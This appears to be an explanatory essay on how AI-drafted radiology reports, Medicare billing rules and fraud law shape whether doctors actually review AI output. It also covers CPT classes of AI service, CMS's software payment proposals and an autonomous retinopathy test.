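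In the reader study *Value of Using a Generative AI Model in Chest Radiography Reporting* (Hong et al., 2025), five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays without AI drafts and later with them. Their average reading time fell from 34 seconds to 20. This was a larger percentage drop than at Northwestern, but only 14 seconds per X-ray.

Unlike those two studies, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta et al., 2024) used drafts with deliberate errors. GPT-4 wrote the simulated drafts, and the researchers inserted one to three errors into half of them. Three radiologists took 24% less time per report with the drafts than with a standard template (435 seconds on average instead of 573), and the number of clinically significant errors did not differ significantly. That is encouraging given how many drafts contained errors, but a study with only three radiologists could have missed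 a sizeable increase in errors. Drafts that are wrong half the time may also keep radiologists more alert than drafts that are nearly always right.

Eun Kyoung Hong, who led the reader study and is now at Stanford, has evaluated more than ten drafting models. She told Palmer that they are generally weak at measuring and precisely locating findings and still sometimes invent them, though some models are much better than others. A wrong measurement is hard to catch at a glance, because a radiologist who sees the nodule may not measure it again. Hall (2026), in *Aidoc's First Read X-Ray Reporting Software Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*, reports that Aidoc also acknowledges the risk of automation bias and says that the radiologist's final approval preserves quality.

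Hospitals can easily count how often radiologists edit drafts, but the count has the same weakness as the agreement rate in the first section. A radiologist who signs 95% of drafts unchanged may have excellent software or may not be checking the images. Comparing colleagues is more useful. If the hospital assigns X-rays at random and one radiologist adds a missing finding to 40 of every 1,000 drafts while another does so for only 2, the second is probably missing findings, or the first is reporting findings that aren't there. Re-reading a few dozen of the X-rays would show which. The hospital should exclude wording changes from the comparison, because a radiologist can make them without looking at the image.

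### What a saved minute is worth

Suppose a radiologist spends five hours a day reading chest X-rays, at three minutes each. Medicare pays roughly $10 for reading a two-view chest X-ray. For simplicity, assume every patient has Medicare, more X-rays are always waiting, and the radiologist keeps the whole fee.

| Minutes per X-ray | X-rays in five hours | Fees | Fees per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
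| 3 | 100 | $1,000 | $3.33 |
| 2.5 | 120 | $1,200 | $4.00 |
| 2 | 150 | $1,500 | $5.00 |
| 1.5 | 200 | $2,000 | $6.67 |

Cutting the time per X-ray from three minutes to two adds $500 a day, or $110,000 over 220 working days. Saving half a minute, about what Huang and colleagues measured, adds $200 a day.

Each minute saved earns more as the radiologist speeds up. Going from two minutes per report to one and a half adds another $500 a day, as much as going from three minutes to two. If the first minute saved was dictation time, patients lost nothing. But little dictation may then be left to cut, so the next half-minute would have to come mostly from looking at the image or checking the draft. As in the first section's model, careful review costs the radiologist more income as reading gets faster.

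Many radiologists receive a salary plus a bonus for work RVUs, and get only part of this money. A two-view chest X-ray is worth about 0.2 work RVUs, so reading 50 more in a day adds about ten work RVUs. If the radiologist is on a flat salary, the employer keeps the extra income and could respond by raising the daily target. The assumption that more X-rays are waiting is realistic in many places. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) cites a Neiman Health Policy Institute study that found outpatient waits for an interpretation more than doubled between 2014 and 2023.

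### Medicare's efficiency adjustment

Medicare now assumes that radiologists get faster over time. In 2026 it cut work RVUs by 2.5% for nearly all services that it does not price by time, including reading scans, in what CMS calls an efficiency adjustment. The American College of Radiology's *Detailed Summary of Radiology Provisions in the 2026 MPFS Final Rule* gives the agency's reasons. Medicare bases work RVUs largely on surveys of doctors, run by an AMA committee. CMS doubts these surveys because few doctors respond, those who do may be biased, and the committee seldom revisits most services. CMS also believes that doctors get faster at procedures and scans over the years without a matching fall in the RVUs.

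CMS took the 2.5% from five years of the productivity adjustment in the Medicare Economic Index, a general measure of doctors' costs, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025). It did not measure how much faster radiologists had become. CMS will recalculate the percentage and apply it again every three years. New services are exempt in their first year, as are services that Medicare prices by time, because a doctor who spends fewer minutes on those already bills for less.

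A radiologist who met a target of 10,000 work RVUs in 2025 gets credit for only 9,750 in 2026 for the same scans. Unless the employer lowers the target, the radiologist has to read about 2.6% more. Medicare's payment per scan also depends on the conversion factor, which Congress raised for 2026 with a one-year increase of 2.5%, coincidentally the same percentage as the RVU cut. The table follows work that counted as one RVU in 2025.

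| Year | RVUs for the same work | Conversion factor | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.000 | $32.35 | $32.35 |
| 2026 | 0.975 | $33.40 | $32.57 |
| 2027 | 0.975 | $32.63 | $31.81 |

The temporary increase hid the efficiency adjustment in 2026, but in 2027 the same work will pay 1.7% less than in 2025, before inflation. These rates apply to most doctors. Those who qualify through certain alternative payment models, in which they take some responsibility for costs and quality, get a slightly higher factor, $32.95 in 2027, as Blake reports. CMS published the final rates on 4 November 2026, and Landi (2026) notes in *CMS finalizes steeper Medicare physician pay cuts for 2027* that the cuts are deeper than CMS proposed in July.

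These cuts are small next to the gains from reading faster. On 100 chest X-rays a day, the 2027 cut costs the radiologist about $23, which reading two or three more X-rays would recover. Medicare's approach could have a larger effect in the longer term. If drafts shorten the typical reading from three minutes to two and Medicare eventually lowers the fee by a third to match, a radiologist who works at the new pace will earn the same per hour as before. One who still takes three minutes, perhaps to study the whole image before reading the draft, will earn a third less.

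CMS accepts that technology affects some services differently from others and has invited data on those differences. Data from AI-assisted reading would show how long radiologists take, but an average wouldn't show whether they saved time by typing less or by looking at the images less. A fee based on that average could make only the quickest way of using the drafts financially worthwhile.

### The certification on the claim

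Medicare requires a written interpretation and a signature, and when a resident has read a scan, the supervising doctor must state that he or she personally reviewed the image. The first section described these rules and the difficulty of applying them to software. On Medicare's standard claim form, the doctor also certifies that the services "were personally furnished by me". The Justice Department's *Complaint-in-Intervention of the United States*, filed in 2024 against The Radiology Group, relies partly on those words.

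A false certification can bring liability under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against cheating government programmes. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim owes the government three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government does not have to prove an intent to defraud. An insider can sue on the government's behalf and receive part of any money recovered.

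Unlike a malpractice claim, a False Claims Act case does not require an injured patient. A claim is false if the doctor bills for a review that didn't happen, even if the report is correct. The law therefore gives signers a reason to look even when the software almost never makes a mistake. But it covers only federal money, and somebody has to discover that the signer didn't look.

### The prosecution of Rajashahker Reddy

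Reddy, the Atlanta radiologist from the first section, opened the images for about one in twelve of the reports he signed. His company, Reddy Solutions, read scans mostly for hospitals without a full-time radiologist. The assistants who looked at the scans cost him much less than radiologists would have.

A grand jury indicted Reddy in November 2009. In July 2011 a trial jury convicted him of 20 counts of wire fraud, seven of mail fraud, four of health care fraud and one of obstructing the investigation, and acquitted him of five other wire fraud counts, according to the Justice Department's *Atlanta Radiologist Guilty of Fraudulently Passing Off Diagnoses Prepared by Non-Physician Employees* (2011). Besides the prison term and the repayment, the judge imposed a $15,000 fine and three years of supervised release.

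Prosecutors in the Reddy case did not have to show that any of the reports was wrong. They argued that hospitals had paid for a doctor's opinion and had not received one, because the reports "did not bear his medical conclusions or those of any other doctor". The same argument would apply if AI, rather than assistants, drafted the reports and a radiologist used a script to sign them without opening the images. More accurate drafts would not be a defence.

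The case gives much less guidance on radiologists who do open the image. Reddy's conduct was extreme, and the evidence of dishonesty, including forged access records, went well beyond unviewed images. The jury therefore did not have to decide how long a doctor must look at an X-ray for the report's conclusions to be his own.

### A closer precedent: drafts written in India

The Radiology Group, also based in Atlanta, had contractors in India write draft reports on scans from American hospitals. Radiologists licensed in the United States were supposed to review the images independently, correct the drafts and sign them. Hospitals intend to use Cognita CXR and First Read in the same way, with AI writing the drafts instead of contractors.

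In March 2024 the company and its chief executive, Anand Lalaji, settled a False Claims Act suit over work done between 2013 and 2019, agreeing to pay $3.1 million to the federal government and several states. They also made detailed admissions in the *Stipulation and Order of Settlement and Dismissal* (2024) in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. One radiologist, identified as Radiologist A, had signed more than 100,000 reports and repeatedly approved drafts without viewing the relevant images. Radiologist A often approved CT reports in under 30 seconds, and in December 2017 approved one for an abdomen and pelvis in under 16 seconds. A CT scan can contain from 50 to more than 1,000 images, so viewing a 500-image scan in 16 seconds would mean looking at about 31 images a second.

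The company had the data to see this. It began tracking review times in 2017, found that Radiologist A's were "notably short" and in October asked for "more realistic" ones. The 16-second approval came two months later. Hospitals had also complained repeatedly that Radiologist A failed to mark urgent findings as critical, a job that fell to the American radiologist because the contractors' software did not allow it. According to the government's complaint, the company's own reports showed that certain radiologists had signed more than 10,000 radiology reports in a month, or over 320 a day without a day off.

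The admissions also include the closest thing to an official standard for signing someone else's draft. The company acknowledged that it could bill federal programmes only if a licensed radiologist in the United States had reviewed all the images, reviewed the draft and made any necessary changes. The rule for residents' readings is similar, but these drafters were not doctors in training and did not sign the final report. The law firm Reed Smith concluded that Medicare expects a real interpretation from the final radiologist, and that billing for one that is only "signed off on" could draw scrutiny.

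The case is a limited precedent for AI. It ended in a settlement, so no judge ruled on what counts as a meaningful review. The government also objected that the contractors had no American licences and had worked abroad, where Medicare does not pay for services. Those objections would not apply to software running in an American hospital. Part of the $3.1 million was for the company's billing under the wrong doctors' names.

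The settlement also shows that this kind of liability can have little effect on the radiologist who signs the reports. The defendants were the company and Lalaji. The government did not sue Radiologist A, who it believed had left the country. A former director of operations and a radiologist who had worked for the company as a contractor filed the suit in April 2019, and the government joined almost five years later. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution noted that the settlement did not resolve whether any patients had been misdiagnosed.

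### Glancing at the X-ray and accepting the draft

The argument used to catch Radiologist A doesn't work against a radiologist who opens a chest X-ray, looks at it for six seconds, reads a draft that calls it normal and signs. The access log shows that the radiologist opened the X-ray, and with only one or two images, the radiologist could have seen them all in that time. Honest radiologists often read quickly too. In the German breast screening study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal, the same time that was plainly too short for the CT scan. The five radiologists in Hong's study averaged 20 seconds per chest X-ray with a draft.

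Liability would also depend on what the radiologist believed. In *SuperValu*, a 2023 case about pharmacy prices, the Supreme Court held that liability under the False Claims Act depends on what defendants actually believed when they submitted their claims. A radiologist has a reasonable defence if he sincerely thinks that six seconds and a good draft amount to an interpretation, but not if he has told a colleague that he no longer really looks. Criminal fraud is even harder to prove, because prosecutors must show an intent to deceive beyond reasonable doubt.

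Patterns across many reports would be stronger evidence than any single reading. In November 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the fraud convictions of Sherley Beaufils, a Georgia nurse practitioner who had signed bogus orders for medical equipment. The court noted that she routinely signed several orders in "impossibly short time clusters", according to Bloomberg Law's *Nurse Practitioner's Fraud, Kickback Convictions Hold on Appeal* (2025). Timing was only part of the evidence, since she had also attested to patient assessments she never performed. A comparable pattern for a radiologist might be 40 X-rays signed in four minutes, or a month of drafts signed with no findings added.

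Drafting systems can record when the draft appeared, when the radiologist opened the image, what changed and when the radiologist signed. McGuireWoods, another law firm, warns health care providers that the logs of AI billing tools can become evidence of what the providers knew and ignored. The same reasoning applies to drafting tools, and The Radiology Group's experience supports it. Choosing not to measure review times to avoid creating such evidence would be risky, since the law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a practice that had never thought of measuring them would be harder to accuse.

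The size of the penalty matters as much as the proof. The federal share of The Radiology Group's settlement was $2.68 million, half of it restitution, so the company paid roughly twice what the government had lost. Suppose a radiologist who owns a practice, and whose time is worth $5 a minute, saves $2.50 by skipping a 30-second look at a chest X-ray. If being caught means repaying twice the $10 fee, skipping the look loses money on average only when the chance of being caught is above one in eight. The minimum penalty in the statute has recently been about $14,000 per claim. If courts always imposed it, skipping would lose money once the chance of being caught exceeded about one in 5,600.

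## Billing codes for AI analysis of scans and pathology slides

Medicare pays the same for a chest X-ray report whether the radiologist dictated it or edited an AI draft. Other kinds of AI have their own billing codes. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, CPT had one such code in 2021, and the panel that runs CPT had accepted 43 by the time the AMA revised its classes of AI service in 2026. Some of those codes take effect only in 2028. Most new AI codes start in Category III, a temporary set for collecting data on new services. To reach Category I, the permanent set, a service needs published evidence that it is safe and effective.

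Having a code doesn't guarantee payment, and where Medicare does pay, the money can go to the software, the doctor, both or neither.

| Service | Pays for the software or scanner? | Pays for a doctor's interpretation? |
|---|---|---|
| Head CT with software that marks bleeding (70450) | No | Yes |
| Blood-flow estimate from a coronary CT (75580) | Yes | Yes |
| AI risk score from prostate biopsy slides (0376U) | Yes | No |
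| Scanning a routine biopsy slide (0753T) | No | No |

### Coronary CT: one code, two payments

A CT scan of the coronary arteries shows where they are narrow, but it is worse at showing whether a narrowing restricts blood flow. Cardiologists can measure that by threading a wire into the artery and comparing the blood pressure on either side of the narrowing. The ratio of the two pressures is called the fractional flow reserve (FFR). If the pressure is 100 before the narrowing and 75 beyond it, the FFR is 0.75. Cardiologists generally treat 0.80 or below as significant.

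Software can estimate FFR without the wire. It builds a three-dimensional model of the arteries from the CT scan, simulates blood flow through them and calculates the FFR at each point. The hospital sends the scan to a developer, usually Heartflow, and gets back a coloured model of the arteries. A doctor then compares the model with the scan and writes the interpretation that the description of code 75580 requires.

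In recent years Medicare has paid hospitals roughly $1,000 for the software's FFR analysis of a coronary CT scan and doctors roughly $35 for interpreting the analysis. Hospitals were paid about $360 for the scan itself in 2025, so the analysis brings in almost three times as much as the scan. About a third of coronary CT scans are suitable for the analysis, according to *What Heartflow (HTFL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Wallace, 2026). At that rate, a hospital that did 1,000 scans a year, all for Medicare patients, would collect about $360,000 for the scans and $333,000 for the FFR analyses. The doctors would share less than $12,000.

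Much of the $1,000 the hospital receives goes to the developer. Heartflow took in $72.9 million for 98,155 cases in the third quarter of 2026, or about $740 a case, averaged over its products and countries. At that price the hospital would keep about $260. Heartflow's adjusted gross margin was 83.8%, which implies that each analysis cost about $120 to produce.

If the doctor's time is worth $5 a minute, $35 pays for seven minutes. In that time, the doctor can check whether the model follows the real arteries and whether a blurred patch of the scan has produced a false narrowing. The doctor can't redo the flow simulation, so even a careful review will mostly catch errors in its inputs.

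### Pathology slides: scanning without payment

Pathologists traditionally read glass slides under a microscope, but AI needs a digital image, so a laboratory has to buy scanners and pay someone to run them before it can use AI. The AMA added 13 temporary codes for slide scanning in 2023 and 30 more in 2024. A laboratory that scans a routine biopsy for diagnosis can report 0753T for the scan alongside 88305 for the examination. It may not report a scan made only for an archive, for teaching or for training an algorithm.

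The scanning codes have generally brought in no extra Medicare money. Medicare set no national price for them, and in hospital outpatient departments it treats scanning as part of the examination. The codes are mainly used to track how often laboratories scan slides, which could support a case for permanent codes. Temporary codes normally expire after five years unless the AMA renews or replaces them, so the 2023 group is due to expire in January 2028.

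Analysing the image can pay much better. After a pathologist finds cancer in a man's prostate biopsy, his doctor can order the ArteraAI Prostate Test to help decide on treatment. The company's laboratory obtains digital images of the slides, and its software combines at least 128 features of the tissue with clinical facts about the patient to estimate the risk that the cancer will spread or kill him. Medicare has paid the laboratory roughly $700 per test under code 0376U. The code has no professional component, so the pathologist who diagnosed the cancer earns nothing for comparing the score with the slides.

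It is unclear what such a comparison would achieve, because a pathologist can see whether a slide contains cancer but cannot see a percentage risk of metastasis. A check could catch a blurred image, a sample with hardly any tumour or a slide from the wrong patient. Finding out whether the score is accurate requires testing it in advance on many patients whose outcomes are known.

Medicare does pay for review of a simpler kind of slide analysis. Pathologists often stain a tumour for a particular protein and estimate how many cells have taken up the stain. They bill 88360 if they do this by eye and 88361 if a computer helps, and both codes include their interpretation. Before the 2026 efficiency cut, Medicare rated the computer-assisted version as slightly more work for the pathologist, at 0.95 work RVUs compared with 0.85 for the manual one.

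### The 2026 revision of the CPT classes

Under the AMA's original scheme, assistive and augmentative services both needed a doctor's interpretation and report. The revised table, from the AMA, keeps that requirement only for assistive services:

| | Assistive | Augmentative | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software produces | Clinically relevant data that support the doctor | Clinically meaningful parameters that identify a particular condition | A diagnosis or intervention derived from such parameters |
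| Typical wording | "likelihood of", "suggestive of", "risk for" | "predictive of", "prognostic of" | None given |
| Must document clinical meaningfulness | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor's interpretation and report | Required | Conditional | Not required |

The AMA made the changes after companies applying for codes and the people reviewing their applications had trouble telling assistive from augmentative services. Doctors had also wanted to know when they had to interpret an output.

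In the table, evidence can partly replace a doctor's interpretation. An assistive service needs no proof that its output is clinically meaningful, but a doctor must interpret it. An augmentative service needs that proof and may not need the interpretation. This is reasonable for something like the prostate score, where a doctor looking at one case can add little. It is less reasonable for software that is good on average but makes occasional errors a doctor would spot at once, such as misreading a blurred scan, because evidence of average performance doesn't protect patients from those errors.

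The boundary also depends on fine distinctions of wording. The AMA's example of assistive software estimates the risk of poor heart function from an EKG. "Risk for" heart failure is assistive language and "predictive of" heart failure is augmentative, though a program could produce the same number under either description. The right phrase isn't enough, since an augmentative output must also be distinct from the input and identify a particular condition. Developers must also document that the result is meaningful, but they still have a reason to aim for the augmentative class, because a hospital can adopt a product more easily if it doesn't need a doctor to write a report on every result.

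### What "conditional" does to the duty to review

In a note on "conditional," the AMA explains that the doctor's work may already be counted elsewhere. The output might inform an office visit, help in planning an operation, or be part of another service that includes a doctor's interpretation. The note gives no test for deciding when an augmentative service needs its own interpretation, so in practice that depends on each code's description. The AMA's example of an augmentative service, coronary code 75580, requires its own interpretation.

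Suppose a future code covers software that measures bone density on CT scans taken for other reasons, and its description does not mention an interpretation. The hospital bills for the software. At the next visit, the patient's family doctor sees the measurement, decides that the patient has thin bones and prescribes a drug, but bills only for the visit.

This shifts review from a radiologist to the family doctor. A radiologist could see that the software had measured a vertebra with a metal screw in it, but the family doctor may never open the scan, and may not recognise the problem if they do. The record may also lack a report confirming that the measurement fits the image, because nobody has to write one.

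The billing classification also weakens the incentive that fraud laws give doctors to look at the scan. A radiologist who bills for an interpretation that never took place has submitted a false claim, but a family doctor who bills for a visit that did take place has not certified anything about the scan. Malpractice law and licensing rules still apply to both, since a billing classification doesn't set the standard of care.

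The rules for office visits distinguish between reading a test result and examining the evidence behind it. When the fee depends on how complex the doctor's decisions were, reviewing a result counts as one item of data, and a higher level usually requires several. Independently interpreting a test performed by another clinician can meet the data requirement for a moderately complex visit by itself. But a visit needs to meet the requirements for only two of three factors (the patient's problems, the data and the risk of the treatment), so if the problems and the risk already qualify, looking at the scan doesn't increase the fee.

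There is a good argument for keeping the requirement for a separate report conditional. A surgeon who plans an operation around a software model of a patient's anatomy will study the model closely and find out during surgery whether it was right, so requiring a report would add paperwork but probably no extra scrutiny. The family doctor with the bone measurement, however, lacks the surgeon's expertise with the image and doesn't get such quick feedback.

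### A proposed category with no physician work

Another proposal would create a CPT category for "clinically meaningful algorithmic analyses", which involve no traditional physician work. In the revised classes, doctors' work on an augmentative output may still be counted elsewhere. A code in the proposed category would describe only the computation. It would be easier to price because nobody would have to estimate how many minutes a doctor spends on the service, but any review would depend on another code or rule.

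AI developers want a payment that doesn't depend on a doctor billing for an interpretation. Radiologists could see a measurement they used to make as part of a reading become a separate product, while patients would still sue them if it was wrong. Molecular pathologists run tests that combine laboratory chemistry with computation, so their difficulty is deciding where the test ends and the analysis begins. Nurses often follow up results with patients, and Medicare normally counts their time among the costs of a service, but a code for computation alone would have no obvious place for that time.

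### Software as a Medical Service

Medicare faces the same question from the payer's side. It sets hospital outpatient prices by sorting services into groups called ambulatory payment classifications (APCs), in which the services are clinically similar and use similar resources. This works tolerably well for scanners and nurses' time. It works badly for an analysis that costs $120 to produce and sells for several times that because of the research behind it. In the July 2026 proposals for 2027, CMS accepted that its systems were not built for such services and suggested an interim arrangement, which it called Software as a Medical Service. Auble (2026), in *CMS Proposes an Interim Payment Policy for Software as a Medical Service*, sets out the main parts:

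- CMS would label 36 codes as software services.
- It would move 21 of them from ordinary APCs to new technology APCs, at close to their 2026 prices. These are price bands for services without much billing history.
- A new billing label, O1, would let CMS track the claims and pay for each service separately.
- Ten codes for algorithmic analysis of laboratory tests would move out of the laboratory fee schedule.

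Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026) lists codes for coronary FFR, automated retinal imaging, fracture-risk software and brain MRI measurements, among others. CMS left some codes in their existing groups because Medicare pays for them separately only when the claim includes no other major service. Otherwise, it counts the software as part of that service. CMS considered bundling more software in this way but worried that patients would lose access to it.

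The choice between separate payment and bundling affects how much software hospitals run. If payment is bundled, the hospital buys the software out of a fixed sum, so it has to believe the software saves money or improves care. Separate payment brings in revenue with each use. If Medicare pays $1,000 per analysis and the developer charges $740 per use, the hospital gains $260 each time. If the developer charges a flat $370,000 a year, the hospital breaks even at 370 analyses and gains the full $1,000 on each one after that. CMS flagged per-use fees and other purchasing arrangements as a risk to the integrity of the programme, and it asked whether to discount additional software services on the same claim. Under the discount Medicare applies to many procedures, a second $1,000 analysis would bring in $500.

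None of this pays a doctor to check the result. CMS pays for doctors' interpretations separately, under the physician fee schedule, so a hospital can collect for the software whether or not a doctor bills for interpreting the result. Medicare could use the O1 label to match these claims with doctors' claims for the same patient and count how often anyone billed for an interpretation, but that count wouldn't show how often anyone looked at the result.

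### Laboratory tests that are mostly software

CMS argued that the services under the ten laboratory codes reanalyse data that a laboratory has already produced, so the company providing them need not be a laboratory certified under CLIA, the 1988 law that also limits how many smears a screener may read. CLIA requires certified laboratories to have a qualified director and quality controls. If an algorithm falls outside the law, the director no longer has a legal duty to supervise it, and CMS did not propose a doctor's interpretation instead.

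Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS Releases Physician Fee Schedule Rule* (2026) calls the legal argument "simply wrong" and suggests that CMS listed some of the codes by mistake. The objection has merit for tests in which the company also processes tissue or sequences genes, because a failure in the laboratory work can spoil the data before the algorithm analyzes them. It has less merit for software that receives a finished image from another laboratory.

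Payment would also have become less predictable, because Medicare's regional contractors would have set prices for the ten tests under the physician fee schedule. In hospital outpatient departments, the tests would have kept roughly their old prices.

In the same proposal, CMS asked whether it should keep relying on CPT. It invited comments on the costs of the AMA's monopoly and on whether another coding system could replace or compete with CPT. The requirement that a doctor interpret assistive output is part of CPT, so a new system would need its own rule about review.

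### What CMS adopted in November

CMS issued the final hospital outpatient rule on 3 November 2026 (Muoio, 2026, *CMS' final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*) and the physician fee schedule a day later. According to Bettelheim (2026), in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*, one of that month's rules kept the central idea by recognising software as a medical service for payment purposes. CMS is still working out what some of these services are worth and has asked the industry for more advice.

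Bettelheim does not say what happened to the separate proposals, including the list of 36 codes, the O1 label and the transfer of the laboratory tests. The details above are therefore from CMS's July proposal and may differ from what takes effect in January 2027.

Device makers want a more permanent arrangement. Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich introduced a bill that would keep qualifying AI services in new technology APCs for at least five years. HealthLeaders, a trade publication, reports that AdvaMed, the device makers' association, supports the bill and that the senators see Medicare's lack of a consistent payment method as a barrier to adoption. A guaranteed price would help hospitals that can't afford to try new tools. The bill would also set payment for the software for years without settling what a doctor earns for checking it.

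### Whether the existing fee covers review

One objection to separate payment is that it pays for the software but gives nothing extra to the person responsible for catching the software's errors. The usual reply is that Medicare already pays that person to interpret the scan, and that checking the software's result is part of that job.

The existing fee for reading a head CT covers the radiologist's check of the software's marks, because the radiologist must read the whole scan anyway and looking at a marked patch takes only a few seconds. If the software also speeds up the reading, the fee more than covers the check. Bettelheim raises the possibility that Medicare will pay rates based on doctors' labour for services that need much less of it. For coronary FFR, the doctor gets a separate fee for the check.

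The objection is stronger when software answers a question that the original reading did not cover. The pathologist's fee for diagnosing prostate cancer was not meant to pay for assessing a prediction of metastasis. Similarly, suppose a hospital runs five programs on every chest CT to take extra measurements, such as bone density, liver fat and calcium in the arteries, and each result takes a minute to check. At $5 a minute, the checks take $25 of a radiologist's time, but Medicare set its fee of roughly $50 for reading the scan without these measurements.

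Medicare's efficiency adjustment makes this worse. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), it lowers the fee partly because technology is expected to save time. But it does not automatically raise the fee when technology adds time. Medicare can pay for added work, as the higher RVUs for computer-assisted stain counting show, but only after someone has valued that particular service.

Payments for software can also reduce doctors' pay. When CMS changes the value of services, spending under the physician fee schedule has to stay roughly within a fixed budget. If an imaging centre's software payments come out of that budget, payments for other services fall slightly. Hospital outpatient payments have a separate budget, so using the same software in a hospital doesn't reduce the radiologist's fee in this way.

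A fee that covers the time needed for review doesn't guarantee that the review happens. A doctor who interprets a coronary FFR analysis gets the same $35 whether the work takes seven seconds or seven minutes. An adequate fee lets a department employ enough doctors to review properly, but it gives an individual doctor no reason to do so unless the payment depends on the review.

### Paying for results

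Several critics would prefer to end per-use payment for AI. Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, argue that current ways of evaluating, regulating and paying for AI encourage uses that are likely to raise the total cost of care. Shryock (2026), in *How should health care pay for clinical AI?*, reports a similar view from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, that today's payment models could make clinical AI either a cheaper form of care or a new source of rising costs.

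Medicare cannot easily pay more for AI that works better. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, says that getting a CPT code does not depend on a standard of clinical effectiveness, and that Congress may have to give CMS new powers. The temporary codes that most AI services get generally do not depend on such a standard, but the AMA does ask for evidence of effectiveness before it grants a permanent code.

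CMS is testing outcome-based payment for chronic conditions in a programme called ACCESS. Companies receive regular payments for managing patients using technology, but they get the full amount only if the patients meet measurable health goals. In November CMS published a plan for AI that would extend outcome-based payment to prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching. The plan's standard for AI is whether it is "better than today", which means weighing its errors against the delays and mistakes of existing care. The administration also wants to expand ACCESS to primary care.

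Payment by outcome gives the organisation a reason to catch AI errors that affect the outcome, whoever catches them. It also gives it a reason to drop human checks that find almost nothing, which is an advantage if the outcome is a good measure of what patients care about.

When radiologists miss an AI's errors on scans, the effect rarely shows up in a hospital's overall outcomes. Suppose two hospitals each read 10,000 scans with an AI that is wrong in 0.5% of cases. At one hospital the radiologists catch half of the 50 errors, and at the other they sign every AI reading without checking it. Even if every uncaught error led to a bad outcome, the careless hospital would have only 25 more bad outcomes. If 5% of patients do badly anyway, each hospital expects about 500 bad outcomes, and the difference between the two will typically vary by about 31 through chance alone. Medicare could therefore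 easily pay the careless hospital more if it paid by outcomes.

Chronic care is a much better fit. If two companies each have 1,000 patients, and 60% reach their blood pressure target at one and 50% at the other, the ten-point gap is more than four times what chance would typically produce. The readings are also available within months.

Even good outcome data may not show what the reviewer contributed. Wallace reports, citing Heartflow, that in a registry of more than 6,000 patients, those managed with the company's plaque software had 34% fewer major cardiovascular events than similar patients managed with the CT scan alone. The patients were matched, not randomly assigned, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap. If the software did help, the figure doesn't show whether the doctors' checks contributed to the benefit.

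### Paying for documented review

Medicare could instead pay the doctor only when there is evidence of review. It already requires weak evidence when a resident reads a scan, in the form of a supervising doctor's statement that they reviewed the reading. For AI, Medicare could require a log showing that the doctor opened the scan and recorded a finding before the software's result appeared.

To deter doctors from skipping review, checks would have to catch them fairly often or carry a large penalty. In the first section's example, careful review of an AI that is wrong in 0.5% of cases cost the doctor $10 and saved $2.50, so skipping it was worth $7.50. If a doctor caught skipping review loses the $35 fee, skipping stops being profitable once the chance of being caught exceeds $7.50/$35, or about 21%. If Medicare audited only 1% of claims and caught every skipped review among them, the doctor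 would have to lose at least $750 for each one caught.

Checking a fifth of all claims by hand would be far too expensive for a $35 fee, but software could check the logs for every claim. Doctors would then have to open each scan and enter something, so they couldn't sign hundreds of reports without opening the scans. They could still open a scan, type "normal" and wait for the AI's answer. To discourage that, Medicare would have to tie part of the payment to the quality of the doctor's first findings, using planted cases or a second reading of a random sample.

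## Autonomous diagnosis: results issued without a doctor's signature

If a payer can't cheaply check that a doctor reviewed an AI result, it can drop the requirement. Medicare pays without requiring a doctor's review for one test, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Software called LumineticsCore, originally IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina and issues the result without a doctor interpreting the images. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

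### What the system decides

LumineticsCore decides whether a person has more than mild retinopathy, or the swelling called macular oedema, in at least one eye. The authorisation covers people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Testing takes place in an ordinary primary care clinic:

1. A member of staff takes two photographs of each eye. In the trial behind the authorisation, the operators had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training.
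2. The software checks the quality of the photographs and asks for new ones if necessary. After three failed attempts, it recommends drops to widen the pupils.
3. Within seconds it reports that it has detected more than mild retinopathy or has not, or that the images are too poor to judge. The result goes straight into the patient's health record, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.
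4. The clinic refers patients with a positive result to an eye specialist and schedules the others for new photographs in a year, as Hanhart, Celi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, describe.

The primary care doctor passes on the result and arranges the referral. Few primary care doctors can grade a retinal photograph, so their signature would add little.

### The trial behind the authorisation

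*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a study that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. Expert photographers took three-dimensional photographs of each retina, wider than the images the software analysed, and a cross-sectional scan. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these photographs without seeing the software's results. The researchers could compare the readers' grades with the software's results for 819 people.

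| Reading centre's grade | Software detected disease | Software did not |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy (198) | 173 | 25 |
| No or mild retinopathy (621) | 65 | 556 |

The published sensitivity is 87.2% and the specificity is 90.7%. The specificity is slightly higher than the value calculated from the table because the researchers recruited extra high-risk patients partway through and corrected for it. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, and it did so comfortably. The software missed mostly milder cases, and it identified 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

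The test caught 87% of cases, with nobody checking its results. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly caught only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard.

The software's maker, a company founded by Michael Abràmoff and then called IDx, funded the trial. As a safeguard, an outside contractor locked the software and kept the company away from the results until the data were final. The system looks for only one disease. It did not flag 6 of 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of 26 with changes that can accompany macular degeneration. An eye specialist might have noticed these signs.

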